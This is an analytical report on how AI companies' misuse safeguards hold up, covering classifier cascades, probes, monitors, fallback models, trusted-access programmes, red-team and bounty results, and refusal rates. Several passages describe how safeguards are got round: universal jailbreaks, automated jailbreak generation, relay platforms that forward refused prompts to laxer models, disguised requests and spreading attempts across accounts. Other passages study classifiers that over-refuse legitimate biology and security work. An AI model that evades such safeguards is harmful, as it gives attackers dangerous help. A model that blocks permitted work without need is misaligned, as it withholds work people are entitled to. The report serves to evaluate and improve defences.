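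The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had more success. It began with an earlier OpenAI model and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of testing, while OpenAI patched the system, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. The institute could read the policy text and the monitor's written reasoning, which made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for an outsider. That access makes the test useful for finding weaknesses before attackers do, but the test gives a poor estimate of how long an ordinary attacker would need.

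OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent would help novices. People without a biology background took one quiz with ordinary internet resources and another with ChatGPT Agent. On questions about one toxin, average scores were 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On questions about anthrax, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but a smaller one remains possible. Quiz scores are also only a rough proxy for success in a laboratory.

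### Later results

By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the time needed varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer.

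Protection in one domain may not extend to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One would expect this gap if a large classifier covered only one subject. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of human effort a less reliable measure of security, because attackers can use computing instead of labour.

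*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures robustness in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a strategy that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost \$24 for Grok 4.5 and under \$300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than \$14,000. The comparison covers each model's safeguards as a whole, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from a cascade. FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety". It held some attacks back, and for some models an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

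Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses the same kind of probe-and-classifier cascade against cyber misuse, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). SC Media reports that a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, but did produce two jailbreaks that worked only on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers also found no universal jailbreak before launch.

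Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Ma (2026), in *Fortune*, reports that research on the models prompted the decision, though a security executive who saw the findings said the work wasn't aimed at offensive use. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30. The department evidently did not think that thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak settled whether the release was acceptable.

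Anthropic added a new classifier before restoring access. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company says that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the revised safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but it is Anthropic's account of a government body's opinion, and it doesn't include the number of attempts or the hours spent testing. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests, so the safeguards may be stronger partly because they are stricter.

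### What a test without a successful attack can show

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the number of successful attacks is a minimum for the number of weaknesses. A test that finds nothing gives weaker evidence. If testers find attacks at a constant rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

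$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

FAR.AI averaged one complete attack every 13 hours over its 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent. Testers averaged one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours over 1,000 hours on Fable 5, and one about every 580 hours over 1,736 hours on Anthropic's probe and large classifier. Ten people working full time would put in 580 hours within a week and a half.

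These figures apply only to attackers with the same skills, tools and information as the testers. A new technique can quickly raise the rate. Someone with a valuable jailbreak may also keep it rather than report it for \$35,000. So no number of failed attempts can show that a working attack doesn't exist.

In one respect, the tests make attacks look too easy, because participants can fail repeatedly without losing access. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That is about a hundred times the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, so an ordinary account with that record would stand out. When OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its account checks, the checks flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. Real attackers would presumably be more careful, and could spread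 their attempts over several accounts.

A count of vulnerabilities also gives little idea of how serious each one is. A strategy that gets answers to only five of Anthropic's eight questions isn't counted, even if one of those answers is the one an attacker needs. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it.

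The first of these depends on the date. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model. Critical is the top level of the proposed scale, so that statement does not rule out jailbreaks at lower levels.

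## What deployed systems report

Real traffic determines how often a safeguard interrupts ordinary users and how much it costs to run. Only the companies that run these systems have that data, and they have published little of it. The most detailed account covers Anthropic's shadow deployment of its probe and large classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

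### Anthropic's costs and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compare that system with three earlier ones:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The costs of the two cascades are consistent with each other. By the earlier calculation, the two-stage cascade costs 0.43 times as much as running its large classifier on everything. If that cost is 27.8, the large classifier alone would cost about 64. The final system sends 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, which matches the table. Either the probe adds almost no cost, or Anthropic assumed so when calculating the figure.

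The drop from 150 to 64 came from a newer large classifier and more efficient software, not from cascading. Cunningham and colleagues put that gain at a factor of three, but their other figures imply about 2.3. Adding a first stage that needs less compute cut total compute by another factor of 2.3, and replacing that stage with a probe cut it by a factor of eight.

The final system refuses 39% more traffic than the two-stage cascade, or about 1,400 more exchanges a day for a service that handles 10 million. The probe may be one reason, because it has slightly more than half the weight in the blended score and flags more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers do. Differences in traffic could also explain the increase.

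Anthropic advertised the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original classifiers' 0.38%. The version of the original design in the table's first row had already reached 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is 32%. If the traffic was comparable, about 93% of the advertised improvement came before Anthropic introduced exchange classifiers, cascades or probes.

The announcement also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, but in the paper it is the rate for all queries. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate should be a little lower than 0.05%.

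Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4 traffic. The shadow deployment was on Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost. If Sonnet cost a fifth as much to run as Opus, the overhead would be about 5%.

Live refusal rates may also be higher than those measured in a shadow deployment, because some users rephrase a refused request and try again, and each attempt can add another refusal.

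### Why OpenAI's two recalls can't be multiplied

OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor covered all ChatGPT Agent traffic from the agent's launch in July 2025. Their recalls, 0.960 and 0.838, multiply to 0.80, so the system seems to catch 80% of dangerous replies.

That calculation requires the share of dangerous exchanges that the filter escalates and the share of those that the monitor then flags. OpenAI measured neither share. The filter's recall covers all biology content, so a question about photosynthesis counts as much as one about modifying a virus. The monitor's recall comes from a separate set of deliberately hard cases, and even a very good classifier can do badly on jailbreaks that its predecessor missed.

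The true recall could be well above or below 80%. Suppose the filter escalates 99% of plainly worded dangerous requests, because they are full of technical terms, and the monitor flags 95% of those. The system then catches 94% of the requests. If attackers disguise the subject so well that the filter escalates only 60% of their requests, and the monitor flags 80% of those, the system catches 48%. OpenAI's results are compatible with both hypothetical cases.

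The filter's results do give a rough idea of the escalation rate. For every 100 pieces of biology content, the filter detects 96, and at a precision of 0.737 it flags about 130 pieces in total (96/0.737). The escalation rate is therefore about 1.3 times biology's share of the traffic. If biology made up 5% of the traffic, the filter would escalate about 6.5% of it.

The system card came out on launch day, so it has no figures for how many replies the monitor blocked in use. It does describe a leak that a test of final answers would miss. Users might briefly see forbidden content in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in an agent's steps, even when the system then blocks the final answer. OpenAI judged these fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

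### Google's deployed probes

Google DeepMind's published error rates all come from fixed test sets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* says its findings informed the probes now in use, but it doesn't disclose how often those probes escalate or block a prompt, which thresholds they use or what happens to a user they flag. The savings in its experiments are therefore not evidence of savings in production.

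The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's other safeguards include trusted access programmes and account monitoring, which Anthropic and OpenAI also have, and a team that investigates suspicious activity across its models.

### The systems in use in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Both companies now restrict biology and cyber attacks, but they do different things after a flag:

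| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | No reply, or one that stops partway | An answer from a less capable Claude model |
| Possible action on the account | Review, stricter blocking, suspension | Investigation, ban |
| Access for vetted users | Daybreak for cyber, a separate programme for biology | Mythos 5.2, through two verification programmes |
| Published evidence on errors | An outside test on biology requests | Changes in the number of blocks |

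OpenAI has kept the two-tier design but changed the first tier. According to OpenAI, Astra has an updated version of the older topic classifier, along with topic classifiers that use the model's activations. The system escalates a message if any of them flags it, which applies the OR rule at the stage where a false alarm only uses extra computing. The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Its restrictions go beyond weapons and include, for example, help with improving a method for growing a toxin and with chaining several exploits together.

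Repeated flags can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts that seem risky. In cybersecurity, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that ordinary users can get. Businesses that serve many people through OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole business.

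A separate monitor checks Astra's own tool use for actions such as transferring sensitive data without permission. It runs while the agent works and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is for approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research among the tasks that Fable blocks. Blocked cyber requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

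Anthropic has extended this approach beyond weapons and cyber attacks. The system card for Fable 5, the version released in June 2026, also describes a safeguard on the development of advanced language models. Anthropic revised this safeguard to send such requests to an Opus model. Opus 5.5, one of the company's newer general models, also appears to have cyber restrictions, because *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it among the models for which security teams can apply for advanced capabilities.

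### Published error rates

The most informative published test of Astra's biology safeguards comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It measured refusals by the whole protected system, including the deployed model's own refusals:

| | Refused requests that it should refuse | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

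Astra's system refused more of both kinds. The measure $d'$, which roughly indicates how well a system tells the two kinds apart, is about 2.7 for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, so Astra's extra refusals seem to come from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to separate them. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in Sol's 1%, and it again assumes that scores follow normal curves. Replies that SecureBio did not count as refusals can also vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

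OpenAI also tested Astra without its classifiers. In the biology tests, the model responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, and it did not needlessly refuse 97.8% of harmless ones. Sol scored 94.3%, 91.1% and 98.9%. The newer model therefore refuses slightly more harmless requests even without the classifiers.

OpenAI now tests the two classifier tiers end to end, so it doesn't have to estimate their combined recall by multiplying recalls from different tests. The test cases are borderline conversations from production, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples of rare behaviour, so precision on them won't match precision on ordinary traffic.

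Anthropic's figure for Fable is harder to compare with the 0.05% in the shadow deployment because it counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch in June. If each session had 20 exchanges, each with an independent 0.25% chance of a flag, about 5% of sessions would have at least one flag. Fable's classifiers also cover far more than the weapons questions in the shadow deployment, so a higher rate is expected.

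Since then, Anthropic has mostly published percentage changes. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that blocks fell by about 60% in cyber security and 40% in biology. If those were the only two categories, cyber security would have made up roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, because $0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 55\%$. These percentages don't show how many blocks there were before or after, or how many were correct.

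### Fallback instead of refusal

When Fable's classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it instead. This *fallback* reduces the cost of a false alarm, so a company can reasonably use a lower threshold. In the earlier cost example, reducing that cost from \$50 to \$5 would lower the threshold from about 1% to about 0.1%.

Fallbacks work only if the weaker model handles harmless requests well enough but can't help much with harmful ones. A student who asks how enzymes work loses little by getting the answer from Opus 5, but a chemist designing a new drug may lose the capability they are paying for.

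A case from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives some idea of how limiting a user to weaker models works in practice. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Anthropic says its classifiers kept the researcher from its more capable models, and that the weaker ones helped mostly with data analysis and study design. It estimates that these models provided only limited uplift.

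This is some evidence for the approach, although Anthropic made the estimate itself and classified the work as dual-use rather than plainly malicious. The weaker models also answered for weeks. A hard refusal might have stopped that help sooner, or the researcher might have switched to another company's model.

Users can set up their own fallbacks. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request came through an intermediary platform that automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator came back with new identities. A classifier can protect only the model it runs on, so blocking a request helps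 less when another capable model will answer it.

### Blocked biologists and security workers

Anthropic promoted Fable 5 partly for drug discovery and scientific research. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that Fable 5 would send some questions about biology, chemistry and cyber security to an earlier Opus model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* says that Anthropic had accepted many false positives by blocking almost all biology questions.

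Anthropic replied that it had done so deliberately. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic also believed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere.

To fix the problem, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It announced the result on August 7. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Much of the improvement was on everyday health and education questions, such as what a blood test means.

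If the test traffic was comparable, Anthropic was willing two months later to let Fable 5 answer at least 85% of the biology requests that the model had been handing over. By the newer standard, the first classifier's precision on biology was at most 15%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no recall figure.

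The new classifier also keeps a *safety margin*, meaning it still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary. Professional biologists gained much less from the update than the general public. Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5, which it had promoted for drug discovery, was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

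Anthropic first made its cyber security safeguards stricter. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 before restoring access in July blocks the jailbreak that led to the export controls in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests. Some of the 60% fall in cyber blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 may reverse that increase in false positives. Anthropic says that the safeguards of Fable 5.2 are as robust as those of 5.1. If so, the classifier must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through.

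OpenAI accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work, and it calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. Astra's 2.4% completion rate on exploit-writing tasks, mentioned earlier, comes from a test of useful defensive work. Astra completed 7.4% of tasks in authorised *red-teaming*, which here means attacking a client's computer systems to find weaknesses. Like Anthropic, OpenAI mainly addresses this problem through trusted access.

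### What trusted access fixes

Under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders, Astra's completion rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9% on red-teaming tasks and reaches 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. On a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completes only 3.5%, so approval doesn't remove every restriction, and monitoring continues.

OpenAI has also built a model for approved users. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown vulnerabilities, chain exploits together and refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. The model is available only through Daybreak. Training a separate model can reduce the model's own refusals, which loosening a classifier can't do.

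Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the cyber programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Claude Security limits what the model can do, so Anthropic has less need to verify who the user is.

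Trusted access is much less useful to people without an institutional affiliation. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity for cyber security access, but its biology programme is for organisations. A student or a scientist between jobs may have a legitimate question but no way to qualify.

Vetting can also fail. The chikungunya grant application described its researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found a link to a military research institute. Someone who can mislead a funder might also mislead an access programme. OpenAI guards against account theft by requiring individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue. It also recognises that the safety of its biology programme depends partly on participants' own controls.

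### The misses nobody counts

A service's refusal rate gives no information about its recall. Suppose two services each handle 10 million exchanges a day and refuse 5,000, a refusal rate of 0.05%. The first catches 45 of the 50 harmful requests it receives, a recall of 90%, while the second catches 500 of 5,000, a recall of 10%. A company can't easily tell which of these services its own resembles, because its records don't distinguish successful attacks from the harmless exchanges that the filter also passes.

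A company could estimate some of its misses by running the large classifier on a random sample of the traffic that the filter passes. In the earlier worked example, the strict filter passes about 9.5 million exchanges a day, five of them harmful. Checking 1% would cost about \$95 a day. But the sample would contain a harmful exchange only about once every 20 days, while the large classifier would wrongly flag up to 48 harmless ones a day. Reviewers might have to check about 1,000 false alarms for each real miss, and they would never find the exchanges that both classifiers miss.

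Account investigations can uncover harmful conversations that no classifier flagged. Anthropic's September report covers five biology cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five is a minimum, since the report would not include a careful user who never attracted attention.

Tests run after an incident have a different weakness, which is that the testers already know what the attack looked like. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had in July 2026 would have prevented its models from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face that month. This may well be right, but safeguards that stop a known attack may still miss a new one.

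Even with complete records, some cases would be hard to count. The bird flu researcher's messages could have helped scientists recognise a dangerous strain early or helped someone create one. To include those thousands of messages in a recall figure, Anthropic would first have to decide which ones the classifier should have blocked.
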